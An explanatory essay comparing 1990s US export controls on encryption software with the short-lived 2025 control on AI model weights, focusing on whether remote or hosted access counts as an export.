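# Export controls on encryption products and on AI model weights when remote access stays open

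## What did the encryption rules control, and what does a control on model weights cover?

Export controls are government rules that forbid people and companies to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad, or require them to get permission first. Weapons and machinery are familiar examples, but the United States has also applied such rules to information that can be stored on a disk. Until January 2000 it restricted the export of most strong encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and files secret. In January 2025 it wrote a comparable restriction for the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The Commerce Department never enforced the restriction on weights and formally removed it in November 2026.

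Both the encryption rules and a control on model weights restrict foreigners' access to copies. Foreigners who could not get a copy of a strong encryption product largely went without its protection, but someone without a copy of an AI model can often still use it by sending it questions over the internet.

### Keys and weights

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number stored as a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one, but each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion, or 65,536 times as many. For a 128-bit key, the number of possible values is 39 digits long, far more than any computer could search. In the 1990s, US officials set their main legal threshold at 40 bits.

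A large AI model is a very big file of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the answers are good. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run a private copy. Most users never hold the weights. They type into a website or an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and a model on somebody else's server sends back the answer. Developers of closed-weight models, such as Anthropic's Claude, keep the file to themselves, while developers of open-weight models publish it for anyone to download. One of the largest open-weight models is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced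 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026).

### Licences and the agencies that grant them

An export licence is a government's permission to export a controlled item. A licence under the arms rules generally covered one foreign recipient and a stated set of uses, according to *Export Controls* (1996), by a National Research Council expert committee that reviewed US cryptography policy. The exporter's contract with the buyer also had to include the limits, such as a ban on passing the product to a third party.

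The United States runs two main licensing systems. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which apply to everything on the US Munitions List. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which was called the Bureau of Export Administration in the 1990s, is in charge at Commerce. Each entry on its Commerce Control List has an export control classification number (ECCN).

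Which list a product was on mattered a great deal to a software company. The State Department could refuse a licence on very general grounds and take as long as it liked, and no court could review the decision. The Commerce Department ordinarily had to decide within 120 days and needed specific grounds to refuse. The law also required it to consider whether foreign buyers could get an equivalent product elsewhere.

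Two features of the EAR come up repeatedly in the AI case. First, when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Second, BIS can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company, without public rulemaking, by sending it an "is informed" letter. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it turned to AI models.

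### Copy, use and output

A rule about software can cover possession of a copy, use of a copy that someone else holds, or the output of that use. Rozenshtein makes much the same distinction for AI between control of the weights, of any access to the running model, and of the dangerous content it can produce.

| Target of the rule | Encryption | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The copy | The encryption program or device | The weights |
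| Use of another's copy | Asking someone else's server to encrypt a message | Sending requests through a website, app or API |
| The output | The scrambled message | The answer, such as a piece of text or computer code |

The encryption rules applied overwhelmingly to copies of encryption products. The ITAR listed systems, equipment, components and software capable of keeping information secret, along with technical data about them, but not the encrypted messages those products produced. The government was worried that a foreigner could run the software. When President Bill Clinton revised the policy in 1996, he wrote in the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996) that encryption software needed control because of its "functional capacity", not because of any information it might convey.

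The White House memorandum *Encryption Export Policy* (1996) directed the Commerce Department to treat source code, the human-readable form of a program, as a product, because anyone can mechanically convert it into a working program. Posting the code on an internet site open to foreigners counted as an export unless the person who posted it took adequate precautions against transfers abroad. A printed book containing the same code did not count as an export, although officials reserved the right to reconsider this for pages that a machine could scan.

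A few encryption provisions covered more than copies of a product. The 1996 rules restricted Americans from giving technical assistance to foreigners developing controlled encryption products. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), internet and telephone companies could obtain any encryption product to serve the general public, but running a private network for a government agency required a licence. This licence requirement concerned a service, though the government enforced it through a condition on the product.

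The January 2025 control on model weights likewise applied to copies of the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes it as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". It excluded open-weight models and closed models trained with less than a set amount of computation. It is much less settled whether the EAR can also cover the use of a model and its output. Rozenshtein thinks some of a model's answers might qualify as controlled "technology", because the EAR define that word as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. He is more doubtful that remote use is an export, since the government has not traditionally applied export controls to foreigners who use American software over the internet.

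### Encryption, from munition to ordinary product

Before 1983, every export of a cryptographic product needed its own State Department licence. Officials then gradually loosened the rules. They let products for banking and money transactions use encryption of any strength, and they moved products that only verified a user's identity or detected tampering to the Commerce Department, which had easier rules. In 1992, under an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, they extended the easier Commerce treatment to mass-market software that used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with 40-bit keys. Stronger products mostly stayed on the Munitions List, so American firms shipped weakened export editions of their web browsers.

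On 15 November 1996 Clinton signed Executive Order 13026, which set the terms for moving all encryption except products designed for military use from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. The move took effect on 30 December. It liberalised the rules in some respects, but the Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) states plainly that the decision decontrolled none of the items. Clinton's order also removed one of the main advantages of being on the Commerce list, the duty to consider foreign availability, on the ground that exports could do harm even where comparable products were on sale abroad.

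The Bureau of Export Administration set out the new Commerce terms in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with exceptions that depended on the product's strength and design. Companies could export mass-market software with 40-bit keys after a single review, which might take as little as seven days. They could export products with 56-bit keys until the end of 1998, but only if they had promised to build or market "recoverable" encryption, and the bureau checked every six months that they were keeping to their plans. Recoverable products let officials with legal authority obtain the readable text without the user's cooperation or knowledge.

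Three years later the government dropped most of these controls. From 14 January 2000 American companies could export encryption of any key length to individuals, businesses and other non-government users, and retail products to foreign governments as well. Developers who posted freely available source code online only had to tell the bureau where it was. Many products still needed a technical review before sale, and non-retail products for foreign governments still needed a licence. The restrictions on seven countries that the US government classed as supporters of terrorism did not change.

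### AI, from chips to weights and back

The AI controls began with hardware. Since October 2022, BIS has restricted exports of advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them, in order to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it dealt with worldwide chip licensing, but it also created ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of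 Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the congressional watchdog, on the announcement's legal status.

The text nonetheless stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. On 12 June 2026, during that period, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, and the company withdrew them for everyone. The weight control formally ended on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. In it, BIS also rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including ECCN 4E091, and wrote that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced".

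There is much more evidence about the effects of encryption controls, which shaped products and sales for decades, than about the effects of controls on model weights. The entry for model weights lasted 22 months on paper, and nobody has seen what it would have done in practice.

### What the controls were for

Clinton's memorandum gave general reasons for encryption controls: encryption products used abroad could damage national security and foreign policy, and international criminals could use them against Americans. The National Research Council committee, which had talked to senior officials, concluded more specifically that the government wanted to delay the spread of strong cryptography because cryptography threatened signals intelligence, the interception and reading of foreign communications. The government also valued the licensing process, which let it learn in detail what American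 vendors were building and influence what they sold. Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign traffic would decline in the long run, and hoped to slow the decline.

This aim explains rules that otherwise look arbitrary. A product with a 40-bit key, or one whose keys could be recovered, could be exported on easy terms because the government still had a fair chance of reading the messages it encrypted.

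The AI controls instead aim to deny rivals a capability. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the uses of advanced models it feared: weapons of mass destruction, more effective conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and cyberattack, and disinformation. The bureau was justifying limits on computing power, not on weights, but the danger it described lies in what the finished models can do. The June 2026 order also grew out of a dispute over cyberattack capability. Morrison Foerster sees the chip controls more broadly, as part of an economic as well as a military contest with China.

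Because the two controls have different aims, a government should regard a service hosted in the United States differently under each. If foreigners in the 1990s had sent their messages to an American company's server for encryption, the company would have had the readable text, and the intelligence agencies would have had little reason to object. But a hosted AI model gives foreign users some of the capability that controls on weights are meant to deny them.

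When a developer serves a model through an API, the weights never leave its servers, so a control on them "would not reach ordinary users", as Rozenshtein puts it. The people it would reach are the developer's own foreign employees, through the deemed-export rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has recognised a similar problem with chips. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the agency's November 2026 rule as a way to stop companies from using remote computing to get round limits on physical shipments. For AI models, however, a government can still restrict the weights while leaving the service open to much of the world. Whether that restriction achieves anything depends on what the weights give their holder that the service does not, and on how well the company running the service can tell who is using it.

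## Why did a foreign user in the 1990s need a copy of the encryption product?

Encryption protects a message only from people who get hold of it after the encryption program has run. The program works on the readable text, so the computer that runs it must have that text. To keep a message secret from everyone except its recipient, it therefore has to be encrypted on the sender's own computer and decrypted on the recipient's.

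Suppose that in 1996 an engineer in Stockholm wanted to send a confidential design to a colleague in Lyon, and neither had strong encryption software. If an American company had offered to encrypt the design on a server in California, the engineer would have had to send it there in readable form, because she had no program to encrypt it herself. Anyone tapping the line could have copied it on the way. The company would also have held the readable design, and a US court could have ordered the company to hand it over. The colleague had no program to decrypt the design, so it would have had to travel to him in readable form too, and someone could have intercepted it on that leg as well.

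Stored information also needs protection. The National Research Council committee heard about a multinational with customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, and the export rules made it hard to install American encryption software there.

Foreign users still needed a local copy when they used online services, and those services may have increased the need. The committee noted that America Online, CompuServe and Prodigy all intended to offer or expand their services abroad, and that the security of those connections might depend on strong cryptography. A weak copy also reduced security for whoever was at the other end. Two programs that support different key lengths generally use the strongest encryption that both can handle, so an American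 bank with 128-bit software got a 40-bit connection to a customer whose browser supported only 40-bit keys.

### Export editions

Netscape, whose browser was the most popular in the early years of the web, was among the American firms that made a weaker edition for export. According to the National Research Council, the downloadable edition used 40-bit keys because foreigners could download it too. The boxed edition sold in the United States and Canada used keys of up to 128 bits. Most Americans also ended up with the weak edition because downloading was so much more convenient.

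Other firms sold the same weak product to everyone. Writing two versions with different key lengths cost relatively little, but marketing, supporting and maintaining both cost much more. American information technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so it often made sense to build only the export-grade version. The committee concluded that the controls had weakened the encryption in many products sold inside the United States. The FBI, which had its own objections to strong encryption, told the committee much the same.

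The export browser contained nearly everything the domestic one did. Farrell McKay (1997), in *Fortify for Netscape*, explained that the export browser's encryption functions had no built-in limit on key length. The browser generated only 40 secret bits and, where the cipher needed a longer key, filled the rest with bits that it sent unencrypted, so an eavesdropper had to guess only the 40 secret ones.

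### How long a 40-bit key lasted

How long an attacker needs to try every key depends on how fast the attacker can test them. At a billion keys a second, the figures are:

| Secret bits in the key | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 64 | 18 quintillion | 585 years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^22 years |

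On average the attacker finds the key halfway through, which makes no practical difference at either end of the table.

A billion keys a second was far beyond an ordinary computer in 1995, but a 40-bit key was still broken that summer. In July Hal Finney, an American programmer, published a recording of an encrypted session between a Netscape browser and Netscape's online shop, and challenged others to decrypt it. The session contained an order form with a fictitious name and address. Damien Doligez, a researcher at the French computing institute INRIA, wrote a program to try keys one after another and ran it on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at three French institutions. The National Research Council reports that he found the key in eight days, after searching slightly more than half the possibilities. That is roughly 800,000 keys a second.

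David Byers and Eric Young had found the key first, about two hours before Doligez, using some 50 PCs, 15 workstations and one parallel machine. According to *Another SSL breakage* (1995), an account from their side, they were only testing their software.

Netscape estimated that Doligez's computing cost about $10,000 and argued that there were cheaper ways to steal a credit card number, according to *WhiSSLing in the Dark* (1995), a report by the news service Newsbytes. Doligez agreed that the break had almost no technical implications, since anyone who understood the arithmetic should have expected it. The price soon fell. In January 1996 Andrew Twyman, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, repeated the break in under eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer. *Single computer breaks 40-bit RC4 in under 8 days* (1996) gives the cost as $584 a session. A year later,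 McKay records, Ian Goldberg at Berkeley broke another 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 machines.

A browser with 40-bit encryption therefore kept out casual snoops but not governments, and soon a determined student could break it too. The National Research Council looked for an analytical reason why officials chose 40 bits, found none, and guessed that the number was a political compromise.

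### Lotus Notes and the missing 24 bits

Lotus Notes, a program for email and shared documents, was popular with large companies and governments, and many of its foreign customers wanted keys longer than 40 bits. In January 1996 Lotus announced a compromise with the US government. The international edition would use 64-bit keys, as the North American one did, but would give the government 24 of each key's 64 bits.

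Charlie Kaufman, who worked on the product at Lotus's developer Iris Associates, described how it worked in *Re: Lotus Notes* (Kaufman, 1996). The program picked a random 64-bit key for each piece of confidential data, encrypted 24 bits of that key with a public key supplied by the US government, and attached the result to the encrypted data. Only the holder of the matching private key could decrypt those 24 bits. Anyone else who intercepted the message had to search through all 64-bit keys, which would take 585 years at the rate used above. The US government could recover the 24 bits at once and search for the other 40, which would take 18 minutes.

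A foreign customer might have tried to remove the attachment. To discourage this, the recipient's program rebuilt the attachment from the message key and the government's public key, and would not decrypt the message if the two versions did not match. Kaufman admitted that software alone could not prevent tampering entirely, but the design meant that a cheat had to modify the program at both ends.

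Under this scheme, the 24 bits travelled with each message and the government received no list of keys, so the bits were useful only to an agency that had intercepted the message.

The arrangement was never secret, but many customers missed it. In November 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that Sweden's 349 members of parliament and 15,000 tax officials used the international edition. The data security chief at the Swedish defence department had not known about the American key, according to a translation circulated by Treese (1997), in *The Swedes discover Lotus Notes has key escrow!* Two years later Kaufman (1999), in *Re: more re Encryption Technology Limits Eased*, complained that people kept "discovering" something Lotus had put in a press release. He called the arrangement the best deal the company could get from the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence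 service.

Lotus's foreign edition was no weaker against the US government than any other product the company could legally have exported, and it was much stronger against everyone else. But a Swedish parliamentarian might have seen the US government as one of the main parties to guard against.

### Strong encryption by permission

In 1997 the Commerce Department came closer to controlling use when it let Netscape and Microsoft export browsers with full 128-bit encryption that the browsers could use only with approved websites. At first, all of these websites belonged to banks. Microsoft called its version Server Gated Crypto. Both companies announced their approvals on the same day in June.

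The scheme relied on digital certificates, small files that websites use to prove their identity. Each is signed by a company that browsers are built to trust, such as VeriSign. Microsoft (1997) explained in its June announcement that when a customer connected to the bank, the browser checked whether the bank's server had a special certificate. If it did, the session used 128-bit encryption; otherwise it used ordinary encryption, generally at 40 bits. The customer did not have to do anything. People abroad who already had Netscape Communicator did not need a new download, according to Netscape's press release, which Glenn (1997) passed on to a mailing list in *Netscape, 128-bit export*.

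An approved bank could not extend its use of strong encryption to others. Somebody on the cypherpunks list, a forum for cryptographers and privacy activists, suggested that a bank might use its certificate to vouch for a new certificate authority of its own. Lucky Green (1997), a regular there, replied in *Re: Verisign gets export approval* that this would not work, because both browsers had a built-in check and would switch on strong encryption only for a certificate from VeriSign with a special extension.

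Microsoft's licence did not require banks to lodge copies of their keys for the police. According to Microsoft, this was because banks already had to keep transaction records and had consistently produced them when law enforcement made an authorised request. The government was thus letting foreigners have a strongly encrypted connection to someone who would hold the readable text and could be relied on to hand it over, but two private individuals in different countries could not use the same code to talk to each other.

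The government licensed companies to issue the certificates, and those companies had to control who received them. VeriSign got its licence in July 1997 after review by the NSA and the FBI (AP-Dow Jones News Service, *VeriSign Gets Commerce Dept OK For Issuance Of 128-Bit IDs*, 1997). The issuing companies promised by contract to give certificates only to authorised users (Baily, *Understanding Server Gated Cryptography*). VeriSign checked that an applicant existed, had the right to its web address and had the government's approval (InternetNews, *VeriSign To Expand Sale of 128-Bit Certificates*).

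Microsoft had already tried something similar with Windows NT. The system would accept another company's encryption module only if Microsoft had digitally signed it, according to *Policy Options for the Future* (1996), another chapter of the National Research Council committee's report. Microsoft signed a module going abroad only if its maker certified that it would obey the export rules.

Server Gated Crypto spread slowly at first. Tom Weinstein of Netscape pointed out in July 1997 that VeriSign's licence meant nothing until organisations began to be approved. In September Microsoft (1997) announced that the system was available and more than 20 banks would use it, including banks in Mexico, Ecuador, New Zealand and South Africa. By March 1999 the government had extended eligibility to online merchants, insurers, health care organisations and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.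 The government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, which made the special certificates unnecessary for new browsers.

This control resembles control over access to a hosted AI model more closely than any other encryption control of the 1990s. Foreign users could benefit from strong encryption, but only when dealing with an approved organisation, and the approval could lapse. Green warned that each certificate put a "MASTER-OFF switch" in the heart of a customer's business, because VeriSign would revoke it if the government changed its mind. Steve Cook, who worked for a company selling a rival product, made a milder version of this complaint in *Re: VeriSign OK'd for strong-crypto exports* (1999). He wrote that the certificates cost $895 a year, against $349 for ordinary ones, and expired annually, so companies relying on them were exposed to any change in the rules.

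The resemblance to a hosted model is limited, because the encryption still ran on the user's computer and the strong code was stored on the user's disk. A customer of a hosted model has no such code to unlock.

### Copies nobody could recall

By October 1997 McKay, based in Australia, was giving away a small program called Fortify that removed the restriction from Netscape's export browsers. The export browser already contained strong encryption, so Fortify only had to change it in a few places to make it use the full key length with any server that supported it, whether or not the US government had approved the server's owner. McKay wrote that the modified browser was as strong as the American edition.

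Users who installed Fortify could bypass the permission system. But as Cook observed, this took effort, whereas the special certificates worked without the user noticing. That difference probably did more to preserve the government's influence than the restriction built into the browser did.

RC4, the cipher in Netscape's browser, had itself leaked three years earlier. It was a trade secret of the American firm RSA Data Security, which licensed it to other software makers. In September 1994 someone anonymously posted the source code to the cypherpunks mailing list, and it soon reached a public discussion group. Bernstein's lecture slides, *boring crypto*, reproduce part of a *New York Times* report from the time, in which RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, said he had been told that keeping RC4 confidential was part of a deal. He presumably meant the 1992 agreement on 40-bit exports.

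The leak let programmers outside the United States write their own 128-bit RC4 software to replace the export editions. This software could still be secure, because a good cipher protects data even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the attacker lacks the key. The leak also made the 40-bit export editions less secure. Secrecy had given them some protection, since few people could search for a key without knowing how the cipher worked. *Re: SSL challenge -- broken !* (1995), a message posted after Doligez's success, pointed out that virtually anyone could now try.

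PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) is the best-known encryption program to have spread abroad despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it in 1991 as free software for encrypting email and files, with 128-bit keys. Copies soon reached computers abroad. US customs investigated him for about three years, and the government closed the case without charges in January 1996. That November, an audience member at a public briefing on the National Research Council's report complained that PGP was "military strength, and it's out there", according to Decius (1996), in *NRC crypto breifing*. A prosecution would not have removed the copies already abroad. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed books of the source code for a newer version and rebuilt the program from the pages, without anyone exporting a disk.

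A foreign user needed only one copy of an encryption program. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas a large AI model needs expensive hardware. Every duplicate was as good as the original. The National Research Council noted that a disk containing encryption software looks like any other disk, and that one program taken abroad could in principle be copied an unlimited number of times. The owner of a copy did not depend on the supplier afterwards, so although the government could punish the exporter, it could not switch the program off.

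The committee thought the controls had some effect even if one copy was enough. Trusted Information Systems, an American security firm, had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, and critics of the controls often cited its survey. But most of what people could download was separate software that they had to find, install and remember to use. A study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with built-in encryption from any manufacturer outside the United States. Some of the specialist foreign products were also poor. One British program accepted a key of a single character, and the manual for another foreign product suggested that someone named Bill might choose "billbum". The committee added that American products were not necessarily any better.

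The committee judged that the controls had significantly slowed the use of cryptography worldwide, mainly by keeping strong encryption out of popular American products that people would have used without thinking about it. Kaufman, who opposed the controls, conceded that they had succeeded by one important measure, because most communications were still unencrypted. The controls did little against the most capable targets. Major powers built their own systems, and the hostile states of most interest to American intelligence were the most likely to pirate American software. It is also hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused, because few Americans were using encryption either, though no law stopped them.

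### Encrypted mail on the web

Hushmail, which opened in 1999, looks like a counterexample. It offered strongly encrypted email with no program to buy or install. Users logged in through a website, much as people now log in to an AI model.

Encryption with Hushmail was less like remote access because it happened on the user's computer. The website sent the browser a small Java program, which encrypted each message before it left the machine and decrypted incoming ones after they arrived. Hushmail's server stored the user's private key, locked with a passphrase that the server did not have. So a foreign customer did receive a copy of an encryption program, over the web instead of in a box. The main difference from PGP was that the customer had to trust the company to keep sending a program that worked as promised.

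Some customers found Java a nuisance, and Hushmail later added a version that encrypted messages on its own server. This was encryption as a remote service. The server briefly handled the passphrase and the readable text, a weakness the engineer in Stockholm would also have faced. Court papers in a 2007 American steroid case showed that Hushmail, a Canadian company, had supplied readable messages from three accounts after US investigators obtained a Canadian court order.

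Hosted encryption was therefore possible, and it had some use. It protected customers from a rival or thief listening in on the line, as long as the browser's connection to the server was strongly encrypted. In the 1990s an export browser's connection usually wasn't, so a foreign customer's text would have travelled to the server protected only by a 40-bit key, however strongly the server then encrypted it. Hosted encryption also couldn't protect customers from the company running the service, or from a government with power over that company, whatever the key length. The operator of a hosted AI model can also read what its users send, but the users still get the answers they wanted.

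## When does export law count remote use as an export?

Between 2009 and 2014 BIS published three opinions on cloud computing. It concluded that an American company does not export anything just by renting computing capacity to a foreigner, and that a foreigner who runs a program on an American server has not received the program. But BIS wrote the opinions before large AI models existed, and it left open whether some of the information the server returns might itself be an export.

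### Downloads and technical help under the 1996 rules

In 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration wrote a special definition of "export" for encryption programs. The definition covered sending a program out of the country, downloading it to a place abroad, and making it available for people abroad to download. A programmer in Boston could therefore break the rules by putting a program on an open website, even if no one abroad downloaded it.

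To avoid this, the programmer had to control who could download the program, but did not have to screen other users. The bureau expected the website to check that each requesting computer was in the United States, warn the user that the program was export-controlled, and require the user to acknowledge the warning. The programmer could also ask the bureau for written approval to use other precautions instead.

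The definition was narrower than usual in one respect, because for encryption software the bureau replaced the standard deemed-export provision with one about transfers to foreign embassies and affiliates of foreign countries. An American company could therefore share its encryption software with a foreign programmer on its staff in California without a deemed-export licence.

The ban on technical assistance applied even to people who exported no software. Americans needed a licence to help or train foreigners if they intended to aid the development or manufacture abroad of encryption products that would have needed a licence if the products had been American. The ban covered US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, American companies and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. An American consultant in Dublin who helped an Irish firm design a 128-bit product needed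 a licence even if the Irish staff wrote all the code. Teaching or discussing cryptography did not by itself establish the forbidden intent, even when foreigners were present.

The government was thus willing to restrict a service, but that service was helping foreigners make encryption products, which would give them their own copies. The definition of an export did not mention a foreigner who logged in to an American computer and ran an encryption program there. Few people had reason to do that in the 1990s.

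### Renting an American computer

By 2008 companies were renting out computing capacity over the internet, and one of them asked how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to it. Its customers stored data or ran programs on shared machines, and the company could not see which programs they ran. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied that supplying computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the supplier sent the customer no goods, software or technology. The supplier also did not have to ask about a customer's nationality.

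BIS added some limits. If the supplier also sent customers controlled software, that was an export. Manuals, instructions or consulting advice on how to use the service also fell under the EAR unless they were publicly available. Americans also needed a licence to provide any service that they knew would directly assist work on chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or on missiles in certain countries. They counted as knowing if they were aware of a high probability that it would. A company that could not see its customers' programs would seldom know this, but an AI developer that reviews suspicious conversations might.

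The company had also asked whether it was exporting the data its customers' programs produced. Under the EAR, the exporter is a person in the United States who controls the sending of an item on behalf of whoever mainly benefits from the transaction. BIS reasoned that ordinarily neither party was the exporter, because the benefit went to the customer, who was outside the United States, and not to the US supplier. This seems reasonable when customers bring their own data and programs, but it is harder to accept for a hosted AI model, because the supplier's model may produce information that the customer never had.

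The EAR did restrict remote use in one case. Companies could export certain computers without individual licences as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS decided that this condition was impractical in the cloud, where a job might run on any one of many machines, and that it did not apply when nobody could tell which machine a user was on.

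The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with foreign nationals who maintained a cloud provider's systems in the United States and might see controlled technology that customers had stored there. BIS decided that the provider did not need deemed-export licences for these employees, because it was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. Clif Burns objected in Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) that the deemed-export rule exists precisely to cover people who are not exporters in the ordinary sense.

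Villasenor (2011), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, pointed out that the administrator had still received the technology, and only the customer was left to hold responsible. Customers usually did not know who worked at the data centre. López-Casero (2011), in *The export control implications of cloud computing*, advised them to ban access by foreign administrators in their contracts, but warned that the government would still hold the customer responsible if the provider broke the ban.

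The 2011 opinion is of little use to an AI developer with foreign employees. It concerned technology that customers had put on the provider's machines, whereas an AI developer owns its weights and decides which employees can see them.

### Encryption software in the cloud

The third opinion applied the same reasoning to encryption software. In September 2014 someone asked BIS about "cloud-based storefronts", online shops whose customers use an application on a server instead of downloading it. Exporters could send one class of encryption software, listed under ECCN 5D002, to most private customers, but they needed a licence to send it to many foreign governments. BIS was asked whether those governments needed a licence to use the software in the cloud.

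The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) that a program was not exported when a foreigner used it on an American server. The user sends data to the server, which processes it and sends it back. Since the program does not move, "there is no export of software". BIS therefore found "no basis for a license requirement", even though the user was a foreign government with access to all the program's features.

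BIS then said that an American company could export the software to a private host in any country except Sudan, Syria, Iran, Cuba and North Korea, so that the host could set up a storefront there. BIS would not regard a foreign government's use of the software on that host's server as a re-export.

The rules on downloading the same class of software are much stricter. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, last updated in November 2024, requires a website offering such downloads to check whether requests from most foreign countries come from government addresses. The user must also confirm that the software is not meant for government use. So the website should turn away a foreign ministry that tries to download the program, but the ministry can run the same program through a browser.

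Burns called this a "literalist" view of software exports in Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)*. He gave the example of a foreigner who uses Adobe Photoshop on an American server and can do everything that someone with an installed copy can, perhaps with a slight delay. For encryption, the literalist view does the US government little harm, because a foreign ministry that encrypts its files on an American server does not hide them from the host.

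BIS qualified this by saying that "there may be export of technology in this context", but did not explain what it meant. In the EAR, "technology" means a kind of information, so the remark may cover some of what the user receives. This matters for AI because a model's answers are information.

The opinion is also legally narrow. The director of one BIS division wrote it about a particular set of facts, and it did not address sanctions, which the Treasury Department administers. Burns noted that an American company serving a customer in Iran would be exporting a service in violation of Treasury's rules, regardless of BIS's view of the software. The opinion also did not prevent the Commerce Department from claiming in June 2026 that access to an AI model is an export. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would settle part of the question by adding remote access to the statute.

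### Which weights ECCN 4E091 covered

The January 2025 control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication. A chip performing a quadrillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips working together at full speed would take about 116 days.

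The real threshold could be higher than 10^26. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes a note to the entry that exempted a closed model if its developer had used less computation than it would take to match the best published model. BIS was to judge this by a range of widely used benchmarks. Whenever someone published a better open-weight model, the control could therefore stop applying to closed models of similar capability. A developer unsure whether its model was exempt could ask BIS to confirm it.

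BIS also claimed authority over some weights that foreign companies had trained abroad. If a data centre contained advanced chips subject to US controls, the weights of a large enough closed model trained there also fell under those controls, including foreign-made versions altered by further training.

An exporter needed a licence to send controlled weights to any country, but an exception removed most of the burden for companies based in the United States or 18 other places (Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom). The exception depended on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters.

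| Recipient's headquarters | Destination of the weights | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| United States or one of the 18 | Anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China | No individual licence, if the site met security conditions |
| United States or one of the 18 | Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Licence needed |
| Anywhere else | Anywhere outside the United States | Licence needed, with a presumption that BIS would refuse |

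A Polish or Swiss company would therefore not normally have got a licence, even to keep the weights in Germany, but an American company could have stored them in Poland if it had a secure enough data centre there.

The 1996 encryption rules controlled encryption software even when it was widely available, but BIS exempted freely available model weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes. A developer needed permission to sell its most advanced weights to a company in Warsaw but could lawfully have published them for everyone, including users in China.

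### Guarded weights and open APIs

The Bureau of Industry and Security set demanding security conditions for storing weights abroad. The data centre had to meet the US government's standards for highly sensitive cloud systems, and an outside assessor had to certify this every year. The server rooms could have no windows. Guards had to patrol around the clock or respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. The weights had to be on machines that held no other organisation's data, and the operator had to vet anyone who could enter unescorted.

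BIS also tried to stop thieves from copying the weights over the network. For each connection that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the operator had to work out how fast it needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and cap it at that rate. If that rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully secured API. Extracting a trillion weights of one byte each in six months would require only about 63 kilobytes a second. A popular AI service sends out far more text than that, so BIS was relying on the API to prevent theft of the weights while still letting users receive answers.

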